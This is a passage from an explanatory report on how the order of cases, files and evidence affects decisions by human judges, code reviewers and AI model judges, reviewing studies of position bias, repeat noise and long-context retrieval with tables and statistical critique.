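Prisoners heard later were also more likely to return to prison after release, by about one percentage point for each place in the order, which gives some reason for doubt. Meier and colleagues conclude that refusing parole increases reoffending. For this to explain the whole pattern, parole would have to lower a borderline prisoner's risk of returning by about 64 percentage points, when only 42% of all the prisoners returned. The margin of error includes effects as small as 13 points, so their conclusion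 may still be right. But the same pattern would appear if the prisoners heard later were riskier in ways that the judge could see and the files did not record.

The parole records are reasonable evidence that later cases were somewhat less likely to be approved, but weak evidence that order alone caused the approval rate to fall from 65% to nearly zero.

### Asylum judges and the previous case

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied US asylum courts, where it is easier to argue that the order of cases is arbitrary. Each court assigns cases to its judges at random, and each judge hears them in the order they were filed. Judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant after approving the previous one. Chen and colleagues estimate that about 2% of decisions would have been different without this effect.

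Even with random assignment, the strength of the cases that reach a court can change over time. Chen and colleagues therefore adjusted for the recent approval rates of other judges at the same court, who draw on the same pool of cases. Any remaining grouping of similar cases would probably hide the effect rather than create it, because strong cases would tend to follow other strong cases. In the parole study, judges who had granted a larger share of requests so far that day were more likely to grant the next one, which could reflect the judge's mood or a run of similar prisoners.

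The effect in asylum cases was stronger among judges who approved about half of their applicants, and who probably see more cases as close. It was also stronger after a longer run of similar decisions and when two successive cases resembled each other. It was weaker among more experienced judges.

Chen and colleagues think the most likely cause is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar outcomes is due to end. A judge who has just approved an applicant may expect the next claim to be weak before looking at it. Judges may instead be contrasting each case with the previous one, as in the experiments on pairs of cases. If so, the strength of the previous case should matter as well as its outcome. The researchers found no sign of that, but their measures of strength were imperfect, so they could not rule out contrast.

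An approval had more effect if it was the judge's latest decision than if it was a few cases back. This suggests that judges were not simply trying to keep to a private quota of approvals, because then only the number of recent approvals should matter.

Asylum records do not show which decisions were correct, so Chen and colleagues also studied two settings where the right answer is known. In a field experiment in India, loan officers reviewed old applications in random order. Among officers who approved a moderate share of applications and whose pay depended little on accuracy, the previous decision changed the outcome of up to 9% of decisions. Stronger rewards for accuracy reduced the effect. Baseball umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a pitch a strike if they had called the previous one a strike, even when comparing pitches at the same location.

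Legal writers often cite the parole study as an argument for using AI in court. A model does not get tired or hungry, but earlier rulings in its context can change its next decision, as the experiments with refund requests showed.

### The order of files in code review

A pull request is a set of proposed code changes, often to several files, that a reviewer checks before they become part of a program. Widely used tools such as GitHub list the files alphabetically by default. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects to see whether files further down the list had more bugs later. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change it included a bug fix to that file. They identified bug fixes from words such as "bug", "fix" and "crash" in the developers' notes. The share of files with a missed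 bug rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth.

These percentages cover only files that somebody changed again, so they do not mean that over half of all reviewed files contained bugs. The effect of position was also very small. Files with a later bug fix were at position 8.95 on average, compared with 8.58 for the others.

Alphabetical display makes the records more useful, because nobody arranges the files by risk. If developers chose the order, they might put the most difficult file first to get help with it, or last, hoping nobody would look closely. But names are still somewhat related to content. A folder called "core" comes before one called "tests", and code that the rest of a program depends on tends to have more bugs. That would make early files look worse, the opposite of what Rahman and colleagues found, but other naming habits could make later files look worse.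 The study did not adjust for how complex each file was or how often developers changed it.

Pull request size also complicates the comparison. Only large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so the percentages for first and thirtieth files come from different mixes of pull requests. The share of files with a missed bug varied much more with size than with position. It was over 60% in pull requests with two or three files, 35% in those with ten, and over 59% in the largest. A better test would follow the same file through many pull requests of similar size, because its name stays the same while its position changes with the other files in the list.

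Each additional file in a pull request also lowered the odds that any given file would get a comment by about 8.7%. If a file has an even chance of a comment in a pull request with two files, its chance in one with twelve would be about 29%. This figure measures how thinly reviewers spread their comments and doesn't show whether they neglect files at the end of the list. Comments are a poor measure of how well someone checked a file. Files with a later bug fix were slightly more likely to have received comments, perhaps because difficult code attracts both comments and bugs.

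Reviewers do not always follow the order in which files are displayed. *Not One to Rule Them All* (Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) examined the order of comments in 23,241 pull requests. In 44.6% of them, the reviewer went back up the list at least once to comment on an earlier file. Some reviewers started with the tests or with the file that had changed most. If reading order affects which bugs reviewers find, a study of displayed order will therefore tend to underestimate the effect.

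Fregnan and colleagues (2022) found in project records that files near the top of the list received more comments. In their experiment, 106 developers reviewed code with unrelated defects in the first and last files. They spent less time on the last file and were less likely to find its defect. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Breaking the Alphabet*, describe the difference in detection inconsistently: developers were 64% less likely to find the defect in the last file, or 64% more likely to find the one in the first. If reviewers found half of the defects in the first file, they would find 18% of those in the last file under the first description and about 30% under the second. Either gap is much larger than the 5 points in the pull-request records. A later bug fix is only a rough sign of what a reviewer missed, which may partly explain why the gap in those records is smaller.

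### Records of decisions made with AI

Nobody appears to have published comparable records for AI adjudicators in actual use. Systems such as the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator could produce them, but the operator would have to log more than outcomes. Each case's log would need the model's version, settings and answer, and everything in its context, in order, including any earlier cases. It should also give the reason for that order, such as filing dates or a random draw. Researchers still dispute the parole study partly because they lack a reliable record of why its cases were heard in the order they were.

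If a person makes the final decision, the log also needs to show when that person opened the file and when they opened the model's recommendation. Any provisional view they wrote down before opening the recommendation would help too. Without this information, a researcher cannot tell whether a judge who agreed with the model had already reached the same view from the evidence. Code review tools have a similar gap, and Rahman and colleagues suggest that these tools show which files a reviewer has opened, marked as reviewed or left untouched.

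An operator can avoid most of the causal problem by choosing at random which party's page comes first. If the side listed first had a true win rate of 53%, as in the example of the model judge with 100 cases, the operator would need about 2,200 decisions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 50%. If the logs are complete and the same version of the model is still available, the operator could also rerun old cases in the opposite order.

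Outside researchers would need access to the data to check the results. According to Glöckner, the parole researchers were willing to share their original data, but the people who had given them access did not allow it.

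## Experiments with models that decide between two sides

Researchers can give a model judge the same dispute in both orders, a comparison that court records don't allow. Suttle and Lillis did this with split appeals. Lukassen and colleagues used newer models and ordinary user questions, and found much smaller effects.

### Fifteen appeals that divided the judges

Suttle and Lillis took 15 split decisions, five each from the US federal courts of appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. A language model summarized the facts and the main arguments on both sides of each case from the judges' opinions.

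Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) then acted as advocates. Each wrote ten arguments for each side of every case, five using only the facts and the central legal question, and five after reading the parties' own arguments. This produced 1,200 arguments, with about four points in each.

The judges were 20 model configurations, which included large and small models with different amounts of reasoning. Each judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side. It had to decide as a court in that country would and name the winner on the last line.

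The main experiment measured how often the better advocate won, whichever side it argued. A smaller follow-up tested the order of the parties. Suttle and Lillis took the trials in which GPT-5.1, the most persuasive advocate, had argued against GPT-4o, the least persuasive, and reran them with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. They chose this pairing as the hardest test, since a judge that recognises the stronger argument should be less easily swayed by order. Two equally good advocates might have produced more reversals. The published percentages are consistent with 116 trials per judge.

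Which advocate argued a case affected the outcome more than which party came first. With GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning as the judge, the better advocate in the most uneven pairing won 68% or 72% of trials, depending on whether the advocates had read the real arguments. Swapping those two advocates would therefore have changed the winner in at least 36% to 45% of trials, while swapping the order of the parties changed it in 17%.

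### Which side gained from its place

The winner changed in 11% to 26% of trials with the larger models and in 22% to 58% with the smaller ones. More reasoning did not generally reduce this flip rate. Among ten pairs of judges that differed mainly in how much they reasoned, the judge that reasoned more had the higher flip rate in seven pairs and the lower one in two. Most of these differences were small, but GPT-5 nano's flip rate was 58% at minimal reasoning and 31% at medium.

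The published figures also show that when the order changed the winner, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with more reasoning, more often chose the side listed second. It kept the same winner in 95 of the 116 trials, which gives each place 95 wins. The first place had 101 wins in total, so the other six came from three trials in which the side listed first won both hearings. In the remaining 18 trials, the side listed second won both.

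| Model judge | Flip rate | Reversals favouring the first place | Reversals favouring the second place | Chance of so uneven a split without position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, either setting | 11% | 8 | 5 | 58% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 14% | 11 | 5 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, less reasoning | 16% | 4 | 15 | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 11 | 9 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 18% | 3 | 18 | 0.1% |
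| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 22% | 2 | 23 | under 0.1% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, with reasoning | 24% | 22 | 6 | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 26% | 4 | 26 | under 0.1% |
| Magistral Small | 38% | 11 | 33 | 0.1% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 35 | 32 | 81% |

Suttle and Lillis count eight judges with significant position bias, three towards the first party and five towards the second. Their table supports only seven. The eighth is Gemini 3 Pro, which its provider retired before the follow-up. Its replacement, Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed no reliable preference.

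Even so, seven is probably too low. The test behind that count treats all 232 hearings as separate evidence about position, but when the same party wins both hearings of a trial, each position gets one win and the trial gives no evidence of bias towards either. If the test uses only the trials in which the winner changed, 12 of the 20 judges have a split that would arise less than 5% of the time without position bias. Four of them favour the first party and eight the second, including all four Claude configurations. This second count may be somewhat too high, because the 116 trials come from only 15 cases and are not fully independent. Chance alone would also be expected to produce one such result among 20 judges.

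### How much of this was chance

Suttle and Lillis compared the flip rates with runs in which the judges decided the cases without any arguments, rather than directly measuring how often verdicts changed when the same run was repeated. They concluded that order usually changed far more verdicts than chance did, but that conclusion is too strong for some of the judges.

In the runs without arguments, GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning gave its most common answer to a case 93% of the time on average. If a judge gives its usual answer to a case with probability $c$, two runs disagree with probability $2c(1-c)$. That is 13% if $c$ is 0.93 in every case. The overall rate would be 7% if the judge always gave the same answer in most cases and picked either side with equal probability in the rest. Chance could therefore account for 7 to 13 points of this judge's 17% flip rate, leaving 4 to 10 points for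 order.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro with more reasoning, the same calculation gives 8% to 15%. Its flip rate of 11% falls within that range, so order may have had no effect on it. The comparison is imperfect for every judge, because adding arguments might settle a case or make it harder to decide.

The direction of the reversals can also help distinguish an order effect from chance, without this comparison. Chance should favour each position about equally often, so it cannot plausibly explain why 18 of the 21 reversals by Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second party. The reversals by GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning split 11 to 9, which could be chance or an order effect that favours the first party in some cases and the second in others. Running each case several times in each order would distinguish these two explanations, because a real order effect would keep favouring the same position in the same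 case.

GPT-5 nano's flip rate at minimal reasoning is close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. In the main experiment, this judge also seemed the hardest to persuade, because the better advocate had only a small advantage. But it usually changed its answer when shown a single argument against that answer. Suttle and Lillis infer that it was poor at telling strong arguments from weak ones. A small advantage for the better advocate may therefore mean that a judge is hard to persuade or that it is guessing.

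### Newer judges and ordinary questions

Lukassen and colleagues used 439 user questions on subjects from programming to role play, each with two answers. People or models had marked one answer in each pair as better when the datasets were built. The judges were prompted to compare the answers on six criteria, such as accuracy and helpfulness, and to ignore their order.

The next table separates the effect of a swap from repeat noise. The last three judges are typed decision models.

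| Model judge | Changed after a swap | Changed on a repeat | Difference, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 4% | 37 points (32 to 42) |
| GPT-4o, 2024 version | 26% | 5% | 21 points (17 to 25) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4% | 3% | 1 point (−1 to 3) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5% | 2% | 3 points (1 to 5) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7% | 4% | 3 points (1 to 6) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 9% | 6 points (2 to 9) |
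| Qwen3.8-27B | 15% | 9% | 6 points (2 to 10) |
| Jev | 10% | 2% | 8 points (6 to 11) |
| Clef | 14% | 0% | 14 points (11 to 17) |
| Tev1 | 24% | 0% | 24 points (20 to 29) |

Position bias is strong in the two older models and almost absent from the five language models of 2026. Verdicts can still be unstable when the order effect is small. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B changed 15% of their verdicts when the order of the two sides was swapped, mostly because they also change many verdicts when the same case is repeated in the same order.

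All eight typed decision models in the study met its rule for position bias, which required the whole 95% range to lie above 5 points. Five leaned towards the second answer and three towards the first. Their prompts also included the instruction to ignore order, but it was not enough to prevent the bias. A typical 2026 language model in the study cost 37 times as much per judgment, so an organisation with many small claims might well choose a typed decision model.

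Clef's developers built it from Qwen3.8-27B, which allows a closer comparison. After a swap, the two models changed 14% and 15% of their verdicts. Clef never changed a verdict on a repeat, so all its reversals came from order, while well over half of Qwen's could be chance. The total risk that a verdict depends on something irrelevant is about the same for both models, but it is harder to notice in Clef, because a user who checks by resending the prompt will always get the same winner. Lukassen and colleagues could not tell whether the retraining, the form of the request or the lack of a written explanation made typed models more sensitive to order.

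### Judges with a strong preference for one place

Other studies from 2026 report much larger effects, though often in older models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) tested judges from four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each judge compared 1,164 pairs of answers in both orders. Reversing the order changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons overall, ranging from 42.1% for Qwen to 78.8% for Gemma.

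A flip rate above 50% is itself evidence of an order effect, because the probability that two runs disagree by chance, $2c(1-c)$, is at most one half. Awuni and colleagues conclude that random errors alone cannot explain the results for Gemma or for Yi, which had a flip rate of 53.4%. The flip rates for the Llama and Qwen judges were below 50%, so those rates alone do not rule out chance.

The judges in that panel chose the answer shown first 77.8% of the time. Given their flip rate of 55.4%, nearly all the reversals must have favoured the first answer. All four model families date from 2024, so the result fits the decline in position bias that Lukassen and colleagues found between generations.

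Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from 2025, strongly preferred the later item when it compared summaries of news articles. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) found 908 comparisons in which order affected its answer. It chose the later summary in both orders in 794 of these, and the earlier one in both orders in only one. The other 113 were less regular, such as a win in one order and a tie in the other. Order affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answer in only 142 comparisons, and its choices were much less one-sided. It chose the later summary in both orders in 68 of these and the earlier one in 38.

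Claude Haiku 4.5's preference for the later side therefore appears in two very different tasks. On the split appeals, 23 of its 25 reversals with reasoning favoured the second party. But its flip rate there was only 22%, so the strength of the preference, or how often it changed the winner, depended on the material. Its successor, Claude Haiku 5.5, showed no clear preference for either position on user questions.

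Order can also affect models that do not compare two sides. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) found that models that approve or block AI agents' actions can change their decision when they receive the same evidence in a different order.

### Does order decide only close cases?

A natural explanation for these results is that order can decide close cases but rarely changes clear ones. The most direct evidence is a test of Jev by Li and colleagues, which Lukassen and colleagues cite. When Li and colleagues reversed the order of two answers, Jev changed 46% of the verdicts it had given with a probability below 0.6, but only three of the 1,293 it had given with a probability of at least 0.9.

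A simple model explains this pattern without assuming that order has a special influence on close cases. Zhang and colleagues treat position bias as a fixed multiplier on the odds that a judge chooses one answer over the other. Suppose the odds of choosing the better answer would be 10 to 1 if position made no difference, and coming second triples an answer's odds. The odds are then 30 to 1 when the better answer comes second and about 3.3 to 1 when it comes first, so it is the likely winner in both orders. If the original odds were only 2 to 1, they would become 6 to 1 when the better answer comes second and 2 to 3 when it comes first, so the likely winner would depend on the order.

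Their estimates for the summary task imply a multiplier of about 3.1 for GPT-4o-mini, an older, smaller model, and about 110 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The next table shows how often the winner would change based on these figures, ignoring ties and treating each verdict as an independent draw.

| Odds in favour of the better answer | No position bias | Multiplier of 3.1 | Multiplier of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
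| 1 to 1 | 50% | 63% | 98% |
| 10 to 1 | 17% | 25% | 92% |
| 100 to 1 | 2% | 3% | 52% |

Reversals are concentrated in close cases when position bias is mild, as the explanation predicts. If the bias is very strong, the judge reverses its verdict even in cases where it would otherwise strongly favour one side. The "no position bias" column shows that random variation in the judge's answers is often enough alone to change the winner in a close case. A high flip rate on close cases therefore doesn't prove that order matters more there, unless the researcher has also measured repeat noise on the same cases.

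Order can influence clear cases without changing the verdict. In a typical typed decision model, swapping the order of the answers moved the probability by more than 0.10 on roughly a fifth of pairs while the verdict stayed the same. This matters if an organisation uses the probability to decide which claims go to a human reviewer, but not if it uses only the verdict.

The explanation also leaves open whether the same cases are close for every judge. If they were, different judges would reverse their verdicts on the same cases, but in the study by Lukassen and colleagues the reversals only partly overlapped. When a swap changed one typed model's verdict on a pair, it also changed another typed model's verdict 32% of the time, compared with 14% when the first model's verdict had not changed. For the 2026 language models, the figures were 14% and 9%. Either a pair that is close for one of these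 models is often clear to another, or many of their reversals are due to chance.

Disagreement among people is also an imperfect guide to which cases are close for a model. Human judges split on all 15 appeals, but GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning had a statistically reliable preference for one party in 11 or 12 of them, depending on what the advocates had read. These preferences appeared across many combinations of arguments, so most of the appeals were probably not close for the model.

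Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found a similar spread among answers of nearly equal quality. Two older OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, with the order shuffled between runs. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for that pair. The figure was at most about 5% for half the pairs but above 20% for eight of the 29. Because the order varied between runs, these figures combine order effects with random variation between repeated runs. Still, pairs with similar average scores can differ greatly in how consistently a judge picks the same answer.

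The split appeals alone cannot test the explanation, because they include no clear cases for comparison. These results don't show whether order would have changed fewer verdicts in appeals that the judges decided unanimously.

### Why the two main results are hard to compare

Position bias appeared in many judges of split appeals, but hardly at all in the newer language models that judged answers to user questions. This difference does not necessarily mean that model developers have solved the problem. The next table compares flip rates within the same model families, without subtracting repeat noise.

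| Model family | Split appeals | User questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11% (3.1 Pro) | 4% (3.8 Flash) |
| GPT | 14% to 17% (GPT-5.1) | 5% (GPT-6.1 Sol) |
| Claude Sonnet | 16% to 18% (4.5) | 7% (5.5) |
| Claude Haiku | 22% to 23% (4.5) | 15% (5.5) |
| Qwen | 20% to 26% (Qwen3-32B) | 15% (Qwen3.8-27B) |

The figure is lower for user questions in every row, but both the model and the task changed. The comparison of old and new judges on the same user questions is good evidence that newer models are less sensitive to order on that task. It does not show how much of the improvement would carry over to a contested appeal.

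The material also differed in how clear the better side was. The 2026 language models chose the answer marked as better in 72% to 80% of the pairs of user answers, so many of those pairs probably had a recognisable winner. The typed decision models were most likely to reverse their decisions on pairs written by two strong models, and least likely to on pairs that set tested code against code by weaker models. These reversals followed irrelevant changes of several kinds, not just order, but they are a reason to expect more reversals when both sides have a good case.

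The texts also differed in length. A judge of an appeal read several paragraphs of facts and two written arguments, while some of the user answers were a single sentence. Lukassen and colleagues found that the relative length of the two answers had no clear effect on how often typed models reversed a verdict, but they did not test whether reversals become more common when both answers are long.

The judges of user answers were also instructed to ignore the order, while the appeal judges were instructed to decide as a court would. Only the study of user questions measured repeat noise on its own prompts, so the flip rates on appeals probably overstate the effect of order by an unknown amount.

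A more informative experiment would give the 2026 models both split and unanimous appeals, sending each appeal several times in each order. Comparing split with unanimous appeals would show the effect of closeness, and comparing old and new models on the same appeals would show the effect of model generation. Suttle and Lillis have published their prompts and code, so the split-appeal part would need little new material.

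## Experiments with models that read long files

In the experiments on split appeals and user questions, the model judges read a few pages at most. A contested claim can come with hundreds of pages, and a model may answer without using the decisive page.

### Finding a fact and weighing it

Suppose the file in the roof dispute has grown to 300 pages, and page 140 is an email from the homeowner complaining of damp a week before the storm. The email badly weakens the roofer's argument that the storm was to blame. A model might miss the email and report that nobody complained before the storm. Or it might mention the email in its summary but still side with the roofer, because it gives too much weight to the weather report on the last page. Asking the model directly about earlier complaints would probably fix the first failure but not the second.

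*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) shows both failures. The experimenters put two conflicting answers to a question into one text and asked models for the answer. Even in texts of about 1,000 words, the models nearly always gave one answer without mentioning the other. In texts of about 25,000 words, some models more often gave neither, because the answers were harder to find. The prompt asked for only a name, which discouraged comment, but the models still left most conflicts unmentioned when the experimenters dropped that restriction.

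Most long-text tests measure only retrieval. The model must find a fact hidden in a long text, and its answer is marked right or wrong. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) audited 11 popular long-text tests and found that retrieval tests commonly controlled where the relevant information appeared, but reasoning tests rarely did. Adjudication requires both retrieval and reasoning, so a high score on a retrieval test is evidence of only one of the skills it needs.

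### From a 20-point drop to a few points

The phrase "lost in the middle" comes from a 2023 study by Nelson Liu and colleagues. They gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which held the answer, and varied that document's position. Models did best when it came at the start or the end. GPT-3.5's performance fell by more than 20 percentage points when the document was in the middle, according to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which ran a similar test on newer models.

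Li, Li and colleagues gave models 20 documents followed by a question, and put the relevant document first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. They asked 500 questions in each of four languages. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's results with the relevant document in its best and worst positions. It covers one small model and the four largest, all without extended reasoning.

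| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (small) | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The smallest of these gaps may be due to chance. The gap between the best and worst of five scores can't be negative, so random variation pushes it above zero on average even when position makes no difference. If any two positions gave different results on 10% of the 500 questions, with no position better on average, the expected gap would be about 2.3 points, roughly what the large models show in English. The gaps of about 6 points in Arabic are too large to explain this way, and most models still did somewhat better at the two ends than in the middle.

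Two DeepSeek models that reasoned at length before answering were nearly unaffected by position. To see why, Li, Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with extended reasoning than without it. In 38% of them, the version without reasoning had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents, and in 28% it had not picked out the most relevant one. Part of the benefit of reasoning therefore came from weighing the documents better, even though the test was designed to measure how well models find information.

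If a model's accuracy in finding facts drops by a few points, the accuracy of its verdicts usually drops by less. Suppose moving the homeowner's email to the middle of the file lowers the model's chance of finding it by 4 percentage points. If the homeowner wins 80% of the time when the model has found the email and 30% when it hasn't, the move lowers the homeowner's chance of winning by 0.04 × 0.5, or 2 percentage points. But the risk is greater when a case depends on several facts. If the model has a 96% chance of finding each of five facts independently, it finds all five only 82% of the time.

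These tests also make the relevant passage easier to find than it would be in a dispute, because the question specifies what to look for. "When did the homeowner first complain of damp?" points to the email, whereas a model asked "Who should win?" must first work out that the date of the first complaint matters. The results of Li, Li and colleagues are therefore closer to a best case for adjudication.

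Whether material at the beginning or end of a text has more influence depends on the model and the text's length. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that large models reading natural text usually recall material near the question better than material at the opening, although it also found a case of the reverse. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites evidence that position has only a marginal effect in practical document search, because it weakens misleading passages as well as helpful ones. This is reassuring for search engines, where the positions of passages vary between queries, but less so for a litigant whose evidence must always go in the middle of the bundle under a filing rule.

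### When the task is in the middle

Zhang, Huang and colleagues varied the position of the task instead of the evidence. They put a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of a long text filled with other maths problems or unrelated prose. Nine models tried 50 problems in each condition. In texts of about 64,000 tokens filled with solved problems, MiMo-v2-Flash answered 96% correctly when the task came last and 8% when it was in the middle.

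Newer models were mostly steadier. Three of the four newest stayed within 4 points of their usual accuracy in that condition, and the fourth, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, fell 32 points, while its predecessor fell 88. But all four did clearly worse when the surrounding problems had no solutions. The next table shows results for six of the nine models on texts of only 8,000 tokens, each with the surrounding text that lowered its accuracy the most.

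| Model | Task at the end | In the middle | Twice in the middle | In the middle and at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 90% | 4% | 4% | 94% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 98% | 22% | 70% | 98% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 44% | 68% | 100% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 64% | 86% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 68% | 72% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98% | 78% | 84% | 98% |

A second copy at the end brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their normal accuracy, while a second copy in the middle helped much less. The remedy was less reliable in longer texts. At 64,000 tokens, it fully restored accuracy in two of the four models tested, but the other two remained 10 and 12 points below normal.

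The errors suggest that the models often solved the wrong problem. When the task was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% when the task came last. Because the surrounding problems resemble the task, the test is harder than most files, in which the instruction looks nothing like the evidence. It is closer to a prompt containing several similar claims, with the one to be decided somewhere among them.

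These failures occurred even though DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 all had extended reasoning switched on. The near-immunity that Li, Li and colleagues found may therefore depend on having the question at the end, where it can direct the reasoning to the right document.

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, found no position effect for a standing instruction. Coding agents, which are models that write and edit software with little supervision, read a file of rules at the start of each session. McMillan added a rule that every new or changed function must begin with a certain comment, and put it at line 2, 63, 128, 187 or 250 of a 250-line file. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, followed the rule about equally often at all five positions.

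With 50 sessions for each position, the experiment would very probably have detected a difference of 10 percentage points, but it could have missed a smaller one. A further statistical test supported the conclusion that the length of the file had no effect, but did not support the same conclusion for position. A rules file of 250 lines is also short compared with the texts in which other models failed.

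The clearest pattern in McMillan's data was that the odds of the agent including the comment fell by about 5.6% with each further function it wrote in a session. At a constant rate, the odds would fall by more than half by the sixteenth function, but the actual decline was uneven, and much of it came in the first three or four. McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and had not set out to test it. If it holds more widely, a model that applies a rule to the first claims in a long session may apply it less consistently to later ones, wherever the rule appears in the instructions.

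### Two sources that disagree

To measure how a model weighs information, separately from how well it finds it, an experiment has to make the information trivial to find. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, used prompts of a few sentences. Before a multiple-choice question, the prompt gave one answer attributed to the user and another attributed to a document. In some prompts the two agreed, and in others only one was right. The experimenters also reversed the order of the two answers.

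The researchers estimated how much a correct claim from each of the two sources multiplied the odds of a correct answer, and made the same kind of estimate for the model's own knowledge. They then divided each of the three multipliers by their sum to get its share of the weight. The table gives the median share for each source across 27 models, and the rest of the weight goes to the model's own knowledge.

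| Questions | Claim nearest the question | Weight of the user's claim | Weight of the document's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | User's | 29% | 22% |
| Common sense | Document's | 20% | 36% |
| Maths | User's | 28% | 20% |
| Maths | Document's | 17% | 38% |

Models generally gave more weight to documents than to users, but the effect of order was strong enough to reverse that preference. This is the closest test of recency in weighing, because the two sentences were adjacent and losing one of them can't explain the result. The test was limited to short claims without supporting evidence, and to GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families.

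In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency with slightly richer evidence. Seven small open models read a series of 16 risk measurements and a written summary that pointed the other way, then predicted whether the risk would be high or low. The later source generally had more influence, though Qwen3 models leaned towards the numbers in either order.

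An experiment in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) seems at first to contradict both results. Models read one web document on each side of a contested yes-or-no question, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, and then answered it. They were more likely to keep their original answer if the document that agreed with it came first. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 3.5%.

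The position of the question may explain the disagreement. Naphade's prompts began with the question, so the first document was next to it. In the other two experiments the question came after the evidence, so the last source was next to it. A preference for the source nearest the question would fit all three results, but a general preference for later material would fit only two. The experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this. Someone could test the explanation by giving the same models the same two documents, with the question first in half of the prompts and last in the other half.

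Source and repetition also affect how much weight a model gives a document. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that when models compared conflicting tables with no source named, many strongly preferred the table in one of the two positions, but a preference for a certain kind of source could override this. Naphade found that repetition was persuasive. When every document opposed its original answer, Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer on 63% of questions after reading separate documents and on 70% after reading paraphrases of a single document. The advantage of paraphrases shrank when the context already contained a document on each side, as it would in a dispute.

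Asking a model which document mattered most to its answer is a poor way to find out. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B to name the document whose removal would change its answer most, then checked by removing each document in turn. The model named the right document on 26% of the questions, with about nine documents to choose from.

### A case file, a code change and a claim history

No published test in 2026 appears to have moved the decisive page within real case files or the faulty line within real code changes. Tests based on court material measure other things. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), which covers Korean court work, tests how well models describe submitted evidence and explain what it is meant to prove. *Gavel* (2026) checks summaries of long case documents for items such as important filings, rulings and appeals. What follows is therefore an inference from simpler material.

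If asked about earlier complaints, a current large model would probably find the homeowner's email in a case file. The larger risk is that the order of the documents will affect how much weight the model gives them. If the roofer's reply comes last, just before the request for a decision, it may get extra weight, as the last source did in two of the three experiments on conflicting sources. The instruction should come last, or at both the start and the end, because some models missed a task placed in the middle.

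Shortening the file helps only if the relevant pages stay in. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) cut texts to a quarter of their length in two ways. One test scattered short facts through long passages of unrelated prose. GPT-5.5 scored 92% on the full texts, 31% after Arjmandi removed the middle, and about 95% when he removed only irrelevant prose. He could identify the relevant sentences from the structure of the test. In a dispute, the parties often disagree about what is relevant, so a clerk or a model that trims the file has already decided part of the case.

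These results are harder to apply to the review of a large code change, because a reviewer looking for bugs has no question that resembles the answer. Human reviewers miss slightly more bugs in files further down the list, according to *Does Order Matter?*, though models may behave differently. McMillan's result suggests that a review rule's position in the instructions matters little, but the decline during his sessions is a reason to check whether the model applies the rule as carefully to the fortieth file as to the first. Reviewing each file in a fresh context would avoid that decline, but the model would miss bugs caused by interactions between files.

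The experiment most similar to reading a claim history is in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025). Models answered questions from an 80,000-token (approximate) list of similar records, with the relevant record in one of eight places. Accuracy was generally higher when that record came later in the list. It varied with position by only 5% for GPT-4o but by 75% for Mistral-large, both of which are now old models.

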